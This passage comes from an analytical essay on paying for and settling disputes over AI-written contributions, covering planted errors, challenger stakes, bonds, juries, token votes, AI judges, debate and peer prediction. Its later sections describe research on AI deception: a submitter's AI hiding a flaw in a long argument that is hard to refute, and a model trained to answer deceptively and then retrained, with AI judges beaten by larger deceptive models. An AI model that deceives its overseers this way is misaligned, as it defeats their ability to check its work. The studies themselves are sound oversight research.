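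A project could plant errors more often and pay less for each. Mamageishvili and Felten's result implies that challengers check everything once the share of planted errors exceeds k/B. In the running example that is 5%, or five planted errors a week at $1,000 each. The total, $5,000, is what it would cost to review all 100 contributions, and it doesn't change with the reward, because a reward ten times as large needs a tenth as many errors. Planting errors therefore doesn't make checking cheaper, but it lets the project pay for outsiders' time instead of its reviewers' time, which may be worth the money when reviewers are scarce.

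The planted errors also have to be impossible to tell from real ones. Landis warns that if only certain participants make deliberate mistakes, challengers may check only their work. Somebody has to cover the stakes those participants lose. A software project must also remove every planted flaw before release, including any that nobody found.

Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, criticise Truebit's jackpots. To stop people from reporting the same error under several names, Truebit halves the total payout for each extra reporter. If one reporter would get $50,000, two would get $12,500 each. Challengers can't predict their income, so they have a reason to form pools that share the work and the winnings, and a pool may end up relying on one member's check. Koch and Reitwießner would instead pay at least two randomly chosen people to do every task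 and compare their answers. An attacker who controlled a sixth of the accounts would control both people at most 2.8% of the time. For human review, this would mean paying two experts to read every contribution, when the project already can't afford to have one expert read them all.

### Planted bugs in bounty programmes

A bug bounty can use planted errors to attract people who would otherwise not look. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) models hunters who each search only if the expected reward exceeds their private cost of searching. A reward for a real bug is a weak incentive because the bug may not exist or may be hard to find. With a planted bug, the company guarantees that there is something to find and chooses how hard it is to find.

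Suppose a company has $500 for rewards and two potential bug hunters, whose search costs could be anything from zero to $1,000. There is a 50% chance that a real bug worth $2,000 to the company exists, and a hunter who searches has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. If the company offers the whole $500 for the real bug, a hunter searches only if searching costs less than $121. If it moves about $160 of that to a reward for a planted bug that every searcher will find, hunters with costs up to $222 search. The chance of finding the real bug, if it exists, rises from 12% to 21%, and the company's average net gain rises from $88 to $111.

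One planted bug is enough in this model, because planting serves only to make searching worthwhile, and money spent on the planted bug that is easiest to find does this best. Planting helps most when the budget is small or real bugs are very valuable. In this example, it stops helping once the budget reaches about $941, because the reward for the real bug is then enough incentive to search.

The result assumes that hunters decide once whether to search, and that those who search may find either the planted bug or the real one. If an AI tool can find the planted bug in a minute, the company may be paying for only a minute of searching. The planted bug should therefore be about as hard to find as the real bugs the company cares about, although easier ones work better in the model.

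If nobody reports a planted bug, the company also learns that nobody is looking closely. Without a planted bug, the company can learn little from a lack of reports. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that reviewers deal with invalid reports by giving priority to hunters who found the planted bug. The company can prove that it planted the bug by publishing a hash of the altered code at the start and revealing the code at the end.

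### How much challengers should stake

Challengers who risk nothing have no need to check contributions before challenging them. In the running example, someone could challenge all 100 contributions, be right about five and collect $5,000, and reviewers would again have to read everything. Landis's model allows for such blind challenges, and the rollups it describes take a stake from anyone whose challenge fails.

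Let D be the challenger's stake. Someone who challenges a contribution without checking it wins B if it is bad, which has probability b, and loses D otherwise. The average gain is bB − (1 − b)D, so if 5% of contributions are bad, blind challenges stop being profitable once D exceeds about $53. That is also slightly more than the $50 cost of the review that a false challenge uses up.

A larger stake discourages weak challenges as well as blind ones, because filing is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is at least D/(B + D). But adjudicators make mistakes, and honest challengers bear the cost. If adjudicators wrongly reject a share e of valid challenges, a challenger breaks even when the share of bad contributions is

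b = k / [(1 − e)B − eD].

The table assumes that adjudicators reject 10% of valid challenges.

| Challenger's stake | Chance of winning needed to file | Share bad before checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| $53 | 5% | 5.6% |
| $500 | 33% | 5.9% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 6.3% |
| $5,000 | 83% | 12.5% |
| $9,000 | 90% | Never |

Raising the challenger's stake to $1,000 does little to discourage checking. At $5,000, bad contributions have to be twice as common before anybody looks for them, and at $9,000 even a challenger who is certain of a fault has nothing to gain. If adjudicators were wrong 21% of the time, as they may be, judging by the earlier figures on journal referees, that limit would fall to about $3,800. Projects with unreliable adjudicators therefore need smaller challenger stakes.

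These limits assume that challengers have the money and don't mind the risk. Cartesi's *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* argues that a rollup must expect honest challengers to be much poorer than attackers, because an attacker can win all the money in the rollup, while a challenger who protects that money gets none of it. Anchuri and colleagues consider Arbitrum's 3,600-ether stake, running costs and required expertise unsuitable for most parties. A project that relies on volunteers should probably stay near the bottom of the table.

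### What cheap AI checkers change

If an AI tool cuts the cost of a check from $50 to $1, the balance point for bad contributions falls from 5% to 0.1%. Planting enough errors to keep a challenger checking everything would then cost about $100 a week instead of $5,000. AI could therefore make these remedies affordable, though it also increases the need for them.

But at $1 a check, the project can run the tool on all 100 contributions itself. It then needs challengers only for the faults the tool misses, which may still cost a person $50 to find. Submitters can also run the tool and send only what passes. Among the contributions that pass, the balance point is still 5%. Cheap checks can therefore remove the obvious faults but leave the hidden ones as common as before, unless the project pays more for finding them.

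Paying many AI challengers has the same weakness that Anchuri and colleagues found in paying many names. If twelve challengers all use the same model, they are likely to miss the same faults, and the project gets little more than one check. Rewarding only the first person to report a fault would work better, because it gives challengers a reason to use different tools or to look where the common tools fail.

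AI checkers also raise false alarms, which matter more as bad work becomes rarer. Suppose a tool flags 80% of bad contributions and 10% of good ones. If one contribution in 100 is bad, the tool flags about 11 a week, and on average fewer than one of them is bad. With a $53 stake, a challenger who files a challenge for every flag makes about $175 a week after paying for the tool, compared with $165 for checking each flag by hand first. The challenger therefore files them all, and the reviewers spend more than half their week on them. With a $100 stake, filing every flag loses $290 a week, while checking first still earns $165, so the challenger, rather than the reviewers, sorts out the false alarms.

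## Disputes that need a judge

Rollups can settle a dispute by having a program repeat one step, but most disputes about AI-written contributions require judgement, such as whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusion. The people best able to judge are usually the reviewers whose time the project is trying to save. Designers have therefore tried to make disputes rarer, hand them to juries, token holders or AI models, or narrow them until a person can judge them quickly.

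### Raising the bond until one side gives up

Reality.eth, a question-answering system on Ethereum that grew out of a design by Edgar (2017), makes each round of a dispute more expensive than the last. Under the rules in its *White paper*, anyone can answer a question by posting a bond, and the answer becomes final if nobody posts another answer within a set time. Each new answer restarts the clock and needs a bond at least twice as large as the previous one. The asker also names an arbitrator, and before the clock runs out, anyone can pay that arbitrator for a final decision. People who gave the right answer get their bonds back and collect the bonds of those who gave wrong answers.

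Suppose Ana reports a bug and Ben says it isn't real. The first bond is $10, and the arbitrator charges $300, six times the cost of an ordinary review. The last column compares posting the bond with dropping the dispute, excluding the arbitrator's fee and any later bonds.

| Answer | Bond | That person's total at stake | Chance of winning that justifies the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: real | $10 | $10 | |
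| Ben: not real | $20 | $20 | 67% |
| Ana: real | $40 | $50 | 57% |
| Ben: not real | $80 | $100 | 53% |
| Ana: real | $160 | $210 | 52% |
| Ben: not real | $320 | $420 | 51% |

Ana can now post $640 or pay the arbitrator. If she pays the $300 fee and wins, she collects Ben's $420 and makes $120. When Ben had only $100 at stake, the fee would have been more than she could win. The arbitrator therefore hears only disputes in which both sides have put up substantial sums. With a one-day clock, this dispute reaches the arbitrator within six days, and each further day of delay requires a bond twice as large.

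The rule filters out weak objections mainly at the start. Ben has to be 67% sure to make his first objection, but once both have money they would lose by stopping, either will continue if the odds are roughly even.

If Ana can't raise $300, Ben wins by default. Reality.eth reduces this problem by letting other people repeat an answer and defend it with their own money. Anyone who does this owes the earlier answerer a payment. In the white paper's example, one person gives the right answer and a richer one defends it with bonds of 16 and 64. If the reward for the question is 100, the person who found the answer gains 6 and the richer one gains 136. Ana would have a good chance of finding a backer, but the backer would get most of the profit.

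The white paper also warns about questions with many plausible answers. Someone who corrects an obviously wrong answer may still lose their bond if a different correction wins. Severity ratings have this problem, so a project should ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a flaw is at least "high".

### Juries

Reality.eth users can name Kleros, an online court, as the arbitrator. Kleros' *Oracle* advertises that the combination can answer "absolutely any question". Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and jurors who vote against the majority lose some of their stake to those in the majority. The losing side can pay for an appeal to a jury about twice as large.

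Larger juries make fewer wrong decisions if jurors make mistakes independently. If each juror is wrong 21% of the time, the rate inferred earlier for journal referees, a jury of three reaches the wrong verdict about 11% of the time, a jury of seven about 4%, and a jury of 15 about 0.6%. At $50 per juror, these juries cost $150, $350 and $750.

Jurors lose this benefit if they all repeat the same AI model's answer, just as challengers do when they share a model. Jurors from outside a project may also know too little about its code. If they are wrong more often than right on a technical question, a larger jury makes the verdict more likely to be wrong.

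### Votes by token holders

Polymarket, a site where people bet on news events, settles most of its markets through a system called UMA. Someone proposes the outcome and typically posts a $750 bond, and anyone who disagrees can post an equal bond. An undisputed proposal becomes final after two hours to two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). A dispute can go to a vote among holders of UMA's token, which takes another 48 to 96 hours.

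Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 Polymarket proposals, or only about 1%. Many of these disputes need no vote, because a first dispute can reset the question and let somebody make a new proposal. The median wait for that proposal was between five and 48 minutes, depending on the version of the system. A software project could similarly give submitters one chance to correct a contribution before convening a jury.

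Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the disputes they studied arose because somebody proposed an outcome too early. A premature proposal should fail even if it later turns out to be right, so at least half of these disputes probably should have ended in a reversal. This is evidence that challengers usually object for good reason, but not that voters decide correctly.

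How secure the vote is depends on what a dishonest majority could gain and lose. UMA needs 65% of the vote to settle an outcome. If a false outcome is worth $1 million to a group of voters, the 65% they need must be worth at least $1 million, so all voters together must have at least $1.54 million at stake. Liu and colleagues compared the possible gains with UMA's stakes in 3,029 disputed markets and found that the stakes were too small in 24.

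Even where the stakes are large enough, UMA penalises voters who disagree with the winning side, so a group that votes for a false outcome and wins keeps its stake. It loses money only if the scandal lowers the token's price. Such a group could also be small. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, found that five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%.

### The Ukraine minerals market

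By late March 2025, people had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Nobody had signed a deal, but somebody proposed "yes" as the outcome, somebody else disputed it, and the token holders upheld the "yes". According to Cryptonewz (2025), Polymarket said the market had resolved too soon but denied that this was a "market failure" that called for refunds.

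Many users blamed one large token holder. ForkLog repeated a claim that this holder had cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts. UMA's supporters denied that it was an attack.

The evidence for a wrong verdict is stronger than the evidence for a deliberate attack. A holder with 25% of the votes still needed the support of voters with another 40%. Those voters may have read the rules differently or followed the large holder to avoid being in the minority, a danger that *SoK* describes. The $7 million was the total of all trades, not what anyone stood to win. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* found no sign that any participant made a large profit.

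Whatever the motive, the person who disputed the premature "yes" was right and, under the usual terms, lost $750. A few verdicts like this could discourage honest challengers even if nobody gains control of a vote.

Liu and colleagues propose a second review after the vote. Anyone could post a bond to appeal a verdict to a trusted authority. The authority would not change the payout, but it would take the stakes of voters who had backed a false outcome and use them to compensate the losers. They prove that manipulation is then unprofitable in every market the system accepts for a vote, assuming that somebody appeals every manipulated verdict and that the authority is always right. In their simulation, if checking the facts costs each voter about $1, rewards of $120 or less attract enough voters in 99% of the accepted markets, partly because one or a few large token holders often provide enough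 stake. A project that adopted this design would still need a reliable human judge, but only for the few verdicts that somebody appeals.

### Bonds on published claims

*A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting online authors post a bond on the accuracy of their content. A challenger posts an equal bond and presents evidence, and a randomly chosen jury with an odd number of members decides. Each juror also posts a smaller bond, and gets it back if they vote on time, write an assessment, and receive an average rating of at least "neutral" from randomly chosen viewers. The winner, the jurors and the platform divide the loser's bond.

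If the winner receives half of a $1,000 bond, a challenger risks $1,000 to gain $500 and needs at least a 67% chance of winning to break even. The system takes challengers one at a time, in random order, until one succeeds or the challenge period ends. Each challenge exposes the author to another possible mistake by the jury. If the jury is wrong 10% of the time, a true claim that faces five challengers survives all five only 59% of the time.

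Barbosa and colleagues prove a limit on collusion. If a share p of the juror pool is colluding, the chance that colluders form the majority of a jury of n is at most

exp[−2n(½ − p)²].

If 10% of the pool colludes and the jury has 21 members, the limit is below 0.2%, and the exact chance is about one in 770,000. The proof assumes that colluders can't influence whom the system draws or recruit jurors afterwards. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, which are probably much more common. If each of the 21 jurors is independently wrong 21% of the time, the jury reaches the wrong verdict in about 0.15% of cases.

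The paper also gives a formula for how many jurors a platform needs. If λ disputes arrive each day, n jurors each spend h hours on a dispute, and each juror gives a hours a day, the pool must contain at least λnh/a people. The paper's table combines disputes per hour with juror hours per day, which makes every pool 24 times too small. For 100 disputes a day, with 21 jurors each spending half an hour on a dispute and each juror giving two hours a day, the table lists 22 jurors, but the formula gives 525.

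Nobody has tried the scheme, and Barbosa and colleagues call their paper exploratory. It is unknown whether authors would post bonds and whether jurors would read carefully. The size of the jury is a more immediate problem for expert review. A jury of 21 at $50 each costs $1,050, more than the project in the running example spends on review in a week. If jurors receive half of the loser's bond, each side has to post $2,100 to cover that.

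### An AI judge with an auction for disputes

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model as the judge. Its markets are for questions that no official result will settle, such as which of several AI models is best at a task. Traders bet on the answer and also submit evidence, such as test questions with solutions. The AI judge accepts or rejects each piece of evidence and gives its reasons, and other traders then have a limited time to dispute the decision.

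Only one trader can dispute the AI judge's decision. Traders bid the stake they would risk in a second-price auction, which normally means the highest bidder wins and stakes the amount of the second-highest bid. The winner writes a counter-argument, and the same AI judge reviews the whole record again. If it changes its decision, the challenger gets the stake back and a small reward from trading fees. Otherwise, the platform keeps the stake.

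Suppose the reward is $20. A trader who sees a 90% chance of reversal breaks even with a stake of $180, and one who sees an 80% chance breaks even at $80. If both bid these amounts, the more confident trader wins and stakes $80. So the platform doesn't have to guess the right stake, and the best-informed trader usually gets to argue the case.

Traders' other bets can undermine this. A trader with only a 10% chance of reversal, but $1,000 to gain from it, can bid up to $113 and beat the trader with the 80% chance. Hossain and colleagues don't account for these bets when they argue that traders without private information gain nothing from disputing. They do recommend limiting the size of stakes, partly to stop rich traders from dominating.

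Their theorems cover the market but not the disputes. They prove that the platform's losses have a fixed limit and that traders gain almost nothing by hiding evidence or misstating their beliefs. The proofs assume the judge has already valued the evidence correctly.

The guarantee against hiding evidence also makes the result less decisive. The market picks its final answer by lottery, with better odds for better-supported answers, and the lottery must be more random when one trader holds a lot of evidence. Suppose one trader holds a tenth of the evidence, and the platform wants to guarantee that hiding it moves the odds by no more than five percentage points. A model that solves 70% of the test questions then has only a 55% chance of beating one that solves 50%. Hossain and colleagues point out that the market's creator can ignore the lottery and use the evidence directly.

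They acknowledge that the AI judge is a single point of failure and that making it safe for real money is an open problem. A judge with a blind spot may repeat its mistake at the second hearing unless the challenger's argument exposes it. A project could instead use the AI for the first decision and a human reviewer for the second, with a minimum stake of $50 to pay for the review.

### Debates that leave a small question

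AI systems can also help a human judge by arguing with each other. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one AI defending a large code change while another attacks it. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The defender traces the calculation, and the critic objects to one step that calls a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can check the version number without reading the rest of the change. This resembles the search for a single disputed step in a rollup, except that the last step can be a matter of judgement.

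In theory, debate can spare the judge nearly all of the reading. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation that takes about a million elementary logic operations. One debater writes out every result and the other points to a mistake. The judge reads only 23 bits, 20 to locate the alleged mistake and three to check it. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always finds the mistake.

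Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, and splits this into smaller claims, that it has no factor in one range, none in the next, and so on. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may take longer than anyone has. An honest opponent who must name the false claim will probably pick a true one and lose. A submitter's AI could hide a flaw in a long security argument in the same way.

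Prover-estimator debate changes the honest opponent's job to estimating how likely each part of the prover's argument is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It splits that part into smaller ones, and the two repeat the process until a human judges the last part. The prover earns more when the estimate was further off.

Suppose one of ten parts is false and nobody knows which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The part the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover earns little. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more parts in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

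Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if its argument is stable, meaning that slight doubts about the parts create only limited doubt about the whole. They also prove that an estimator can defeat false arguments on average without much more computing power than the prover. But their bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each additional part, so the prover can use only a few parts at each step. Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in the original theorem's definition of stability.

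Those three and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the opponent either shows that the argument is too fragile or picks one part to examine. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 do not support it, so a random pick has about a one in four chance of finding one of them, and eleven picks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the prover had said that only 50 studies supported the claim, a single bad one would overturn it, and the opponent would have to check them all. Under the protocol's rules, the prover loses if the argument is this fragile.

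Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for every question, not just on average. However, the work multiplies when each part has parts of its own. With three such levels, a random path finds the flaw one time in 64, and the opponent needs 191 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if verdicts are its only source of information about human judgement. If the opponent can recognise a flaw, a person has to judge only that flaw, but debate may take longer than an ordinary review if every attempt needs a human verdict.

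Debate suits a paper that rests on many independent studies better than a report of an attack that takes ten steps. The attack fails if any step fails, and checking one step at random would find a single false step only one time in ten. Running a demonstration tests all ten at once. The theorems also assume that the human's verdict is correct, whereas experiments so far have mostly used AI models as judges. Those experiments showed some gains in accuracy on standard test questions, which are very different from disputes in which both sides have money at risk.

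### Cost, delay and error

The table compares the methods for a single dispute. The times for juries, AI judges and debates are rough guesses, as are the costs of AI judges and debates.

| Method | Cost of a decision | Time | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling bonds | Nothing, or $300 if someone calls the arbitrator | One clock period per answer | The poorer side gives up |
| Jury of seven experts | $350 | Days | Jurors share a mistake |
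| UMA vote | Usually a $750 bond from the loser | Two to four days | A few holders control the vote |
| AI judge | Less than $1 | Minutes | The same blind spot at both hearings |
| AI debate with a human judge | Computing and part of a $50 review | Hours | Neither AI can find the flaw |

An AI judge is cheap enough for a project to let it make every first decision. More expensive methods are worth using only if they correct enough of its mistakes, and how many is enough depends on the stakes.

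Adjudicators' mistakes limit how small or large deposits and challengers' stakes can be. Suppose winning a dispute is worth W and the adjudicator is wrong with probability e. For either side, a stake deters dishonest parties only if it is at least We/(1 − e), and honest parties accept it only if it is at most W(1 − e)/e.

| Adjudicator's error rate | Smallest stake that deters dishonest parties | Largest stake honest parties accept |
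|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $99,000 |
| 10% | $111 | $9,000 |
| 21% | $266 | $3,762 |
| 40% | $667 | $1,500 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The limits on the stake move closer together as the adjudicator becomes less accurate. At 50% accuracy they meet, and a stake no longer separates honest parties from dishonest ones. Reviewing only some contributions raises both limits, but they still meet at 50%.

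Escalating bonds don't avoid the problem. Ana's $120 profit assumed that the arbitrator was always right. If the arbitrator is wrong 21% of the time, in those cases she loses her $210 in bonds and the $300 fee, a total of $510. Even if she is certain that the bug is real, she loses about $12 on average, slightly more than the $10 she would have lost by giving up when Ben first objected.

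## Rewarding reviewers by comparing their reports

Every method of settling disputes described so far needs someone or something to decide who is right. Peer prediction avoids this by paying people according to how their verdicts on the same contributions compare. If it worked well, a project could hire outsiders to read everything and have its own reviewers check only a few contributions.

### Why paying for agreement fails

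Suppose the project in the running example pays outside raters to mark each contribution "fine" or "bad". Of the 100 contributions, 80 are good, and a rater who reads carefully is right 90% of the time. The simplest scheme pairs raters at random and pays each $10 when they agree. Two careful raters agree 82% of the time (81% when both are right and 1% when both are wrong), so each earns $8.20 on average. If all raters mark everything "fine" without reading, they always agree and each earns $10.

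A careful rater may have a reason to lie even if the others are honest. Suppose raters know that only 5% of contributions are bad. A rater who finds a fault may be mistaken, and the chance that another careful rater will also say "bad" is only 36%. Saying "fine" therefore pays better, and the fault goes unreported.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005 with a method that solves this second problem. It converts each verdict into a forecast of what the other rater will say and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, "bad" becomes a forecast that the other rater has a 36% chance of saying "bad", and "fine" becomes a forecast of 10%. A rater who has found a fault believes the chance is 36%, so under the earlier rule, which charges $100 × (q − x)², they pay about $23 on average for saying "bad" and $29 for saying "fine".

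To make the conversion, the project has to know how common bad contributions are and how accurate raters are. Raters also still pay less if everybody says "fine" than if everybody is honest, about $1.10 each compared with an average of $11. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that honesty is not necessarily the best-paid outcome under methods of this kind.

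### Subtracting the agreement that needs no reading

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own rule uses raters' verdicts on other contributions to estimate how often they would agree without reading. In its simplest version, a rater gains a point for agreeing with a peer about a contribution they both rated, and loses a point if the rater's verdict on a second contribution matches the peer's verdict on a third. The table shows the average scores when 80% of contributions are good.

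| What both raters do | Agree on the same contribution | Agree across different contributions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "fine" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Say "bad" at random, 20% of the time | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Read carefully | 82% | 62% | 0.20 |

If a share g of contributions are good and raters are right with probability h, the average score for careful reading is

2(2h − 1)²g(1 − g).

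(The paper's derivation drops the 2, which doesn't affect the incentives.) If careful reading costs a rater $10 per contribution, a point has to be worth about $49. When bad contributions are rarer, raters would agree more often without reading, so careful reading earns fewer points. A point has to be worth about $164 if 5% of contributions are bad, and $789 if 1% are. Challengers face the same problem in the verifier's dilemma.

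A careful rater would also lose $49 on about 11% of contributions. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every payment so that nobody loses money, but this would raise the average payment to $59, more than the $50 cost of an expert review. The scheme therefore saves money only if raters accept occasional losses, which means they have to post a stake.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest effort is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to depart from it. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays raters more. If there is any chance that a rater's peer is a trusted expert, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium. The proofs assume that raters don't know who their peers are and that someone who hasn't read a contribution can only guess.

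A later rule by Yuqing Kong makes honesty the best choice whatever the other rater does. Two raters judge at least four of the same contributions, which the project splits into two groups. For each group, the project counts the pairs of verdicts in a two-by-two table and calculates its determinant, which is the product of the two counts where the raters agree minus the product of the two where they disagree. The score is the product of the two determinants. A rater who always says "fine" leaves a row of each table empty, so both determinants are zero and so is the score.

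*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) proves that no useful rule of this general type works with three or fewer shared contributions, and that Kong's rule is the only one that works with four or five. If the number of shared contributions can vary, another rule needs fewer than three on average. But payments under Kong's rule are very irregular. In the running example, two careful raters who share four contributions would score zero about 94% of the time.

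### Coordinating on a cheap signal

Raters who don't read the work can often do better than guessing. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade each other's essays. Every student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammar at a glance, so grades based on these features can agree even if nobody reads the essay.

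Suppose 20% of the contributions in the running example are untidy, and that tidiness is unrelated to quality. If raters mark the untidy ones "bad" and the rest "fine", they always agree about the same contribution, and agree 68% of the time across different ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them 0.32 points, compared with 0.20 for careful reading. At $49 a point, they earn $15.68 for a glance, while careful raters earn about $10, which is just enough to compensate them for the effort of reading.

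Gao and colleagues prove that no rule can prevent this if it uses only the raters' reports, works for any group of three or more, and requires no advance knowledge of how their verdicts are distributed. In their proof, raters can all report a signal that takes no effort to observe but has the same statistical pattern as careful verdicts. They earn the same either way, so they all prefer to report the effortless signal.

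The project can break the tie by having its own reviewers check some of the ratings. It then has to decide how to pay for the ratings they don't check. Gao and colleagues compare peer prediction with a flat reward. Suppose careful reading earns a rater $50 more on a checked contribution than not reading would, and costs $10. With a flat reward for everything else, careful reading is worthwhile once reviewers check 20% of contributions. With peer prediction, raters who coordinate on tidiness earn $5.64 more than careful ones on each unchecked contribution. If reviewers check a share r, honesty pays better than coordination only when

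50r − 5.64(1 − r) ≥ 10,

which requires r to be at least 28%. Adding peer prediction therefore raises the number of checks from 20 to 28 per 100 contributions, more than the project can do. The flat reward also gives a stronger guarantee, because reading is then worthwhile whatever the other raters do.

The general theorem applies when coordinating without reading is an equilibrium and would reward everyone more than honesty even if reading took no effort and nobody checked. Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly natural assumptions, every rule they knew of that needs no advance knowledge meets this condition. In their model, the signal that raters can coordinate on without reading takes no effort to get, is identical for all raters and is unrelated to quality. They also count only the number of checks and ignore the cost of rewards, which suits grades or points better than money.

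Evidence from real people is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported honestly and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. They also used the flat reward in a large class over three years and found that it worked well.

### Replies to the objection

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the theorem depends on restrictive assumptions. One is that the size of the reward is fixed. In the example above, doubling the reward for careful reading on checked contributions would halve the checks needed under the flat scheme, so the minimum number of checks means little unless the budget is also fixed. Another is that the project pays for each contribution separately. Ranking raters against each other and paying the best ones more can motivate them for less money. They also question whether careless raters would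 all see the same signal.

Their alternative measure is the share of tasks an expert would have to check to motivate the same effort for the same money. They simulated 50 raters, each of whom judged 50 of 500 tasks. When raters put in 60% of full effort, paying for simple agreement was equivalent to checking more than 60% of the tasks, and an extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule was equivalent to checking slightly less than 50%. When raters put in little effort, their peers' verdicts were mostly noise, and all the rules were equivalent to much less checking. Kong's rule did badly because its scores varied so much.

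These results are too optimistic for a project whose raters can coordinate. Simple payments for agreement do so well because the simulated raters report what they see, and those who make no effort guess at random. Xu and colleagues accept that signals that take little effort to observe remain a serious problem in practice. For example, people who rate AI answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

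A possible remedy by Kong and Grant Schoenebeck also pays careful raters for predicting what careless ones will say. Someone who has found the error in a polished bug report can guess that a careless rater will approve the report, but the careless rater can't guess what the error is. This works only if careful raters also notice whatever careless raters base their judgments on.

AI has given raters another signal they can report with little effort, because they can all ask the same chatbot. Suppose the chatbot is right only 60% of the time and every rater copies its answer. The raters then always agree, and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them 0.49 points, more than twice what it gives independent raters who are right 90% of the time.

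### Peer prediction between language models

Researchers have also applied peer prediction to AI models, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score a model's answer by how much it helps a second model, the expert, predict a third model's answer. If reading the first model's answer raises the probability the expert gives to the third model's answer from 20% to 40%, the score is the natural logarithm of 40/20, or about 0.69.

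Researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert model used to produce the scores had only 135 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters used as an ordinary judge worked less well. In separate tests, ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times. Peer prediction took 20 to 80 GPU-hours to score 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for an ordinary judge.

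The main theorems cover deception by a model acting alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. In the training experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive. The results therefore provide little evidence about contributions that many copies of the same misleading model have rated.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses Kong's rule to reward several different models for judging another model's answers. The judges adjust their behaviour to increase their rewards, and their majority verdict guides the model that writes the answers. This improved factual accuracy on standard test questions by more than 10% over existing methods.

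Reviews of papers and code changes are open-ended, unlike the short answers to test questions, so Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a model to judge whether two texts respond to the same source. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model recognises plus the share of different-source pairs it rejects, minus one. They tested whether two faithful responses would score higher than a faithful response paired with a distorted or lazy one. On an accuracy measure where guessing gets 0.5, the method got between 0.70 and 0.77 for nine translation and summarising tasks, but only 0.54 for peer reviews of machine-learning papers.

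Peer review is the task closest to what a project needs, so the 0.54 is discouraging. Robertson and Koyejo also did not test responses written to maximise overlap. An AI could fill a review with details from the paper, which would make it easy to match with other reviews of the same paper without making it any more useful.

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) proposes a method that needs only one rater. It compares the rater's repeated attempts at the same task with their attempts at different tasks. The paper acknowledges that what repeated attempts have in common may not be information about the task. For instance, if a model makes the same mistake every time, its attempts will match even though they are wrong.

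### How often models make the same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

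Human errors are less correlated than those of AI models, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, *SynthAVE* (2026) and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, have all applied this formula to AI judges.

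| Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
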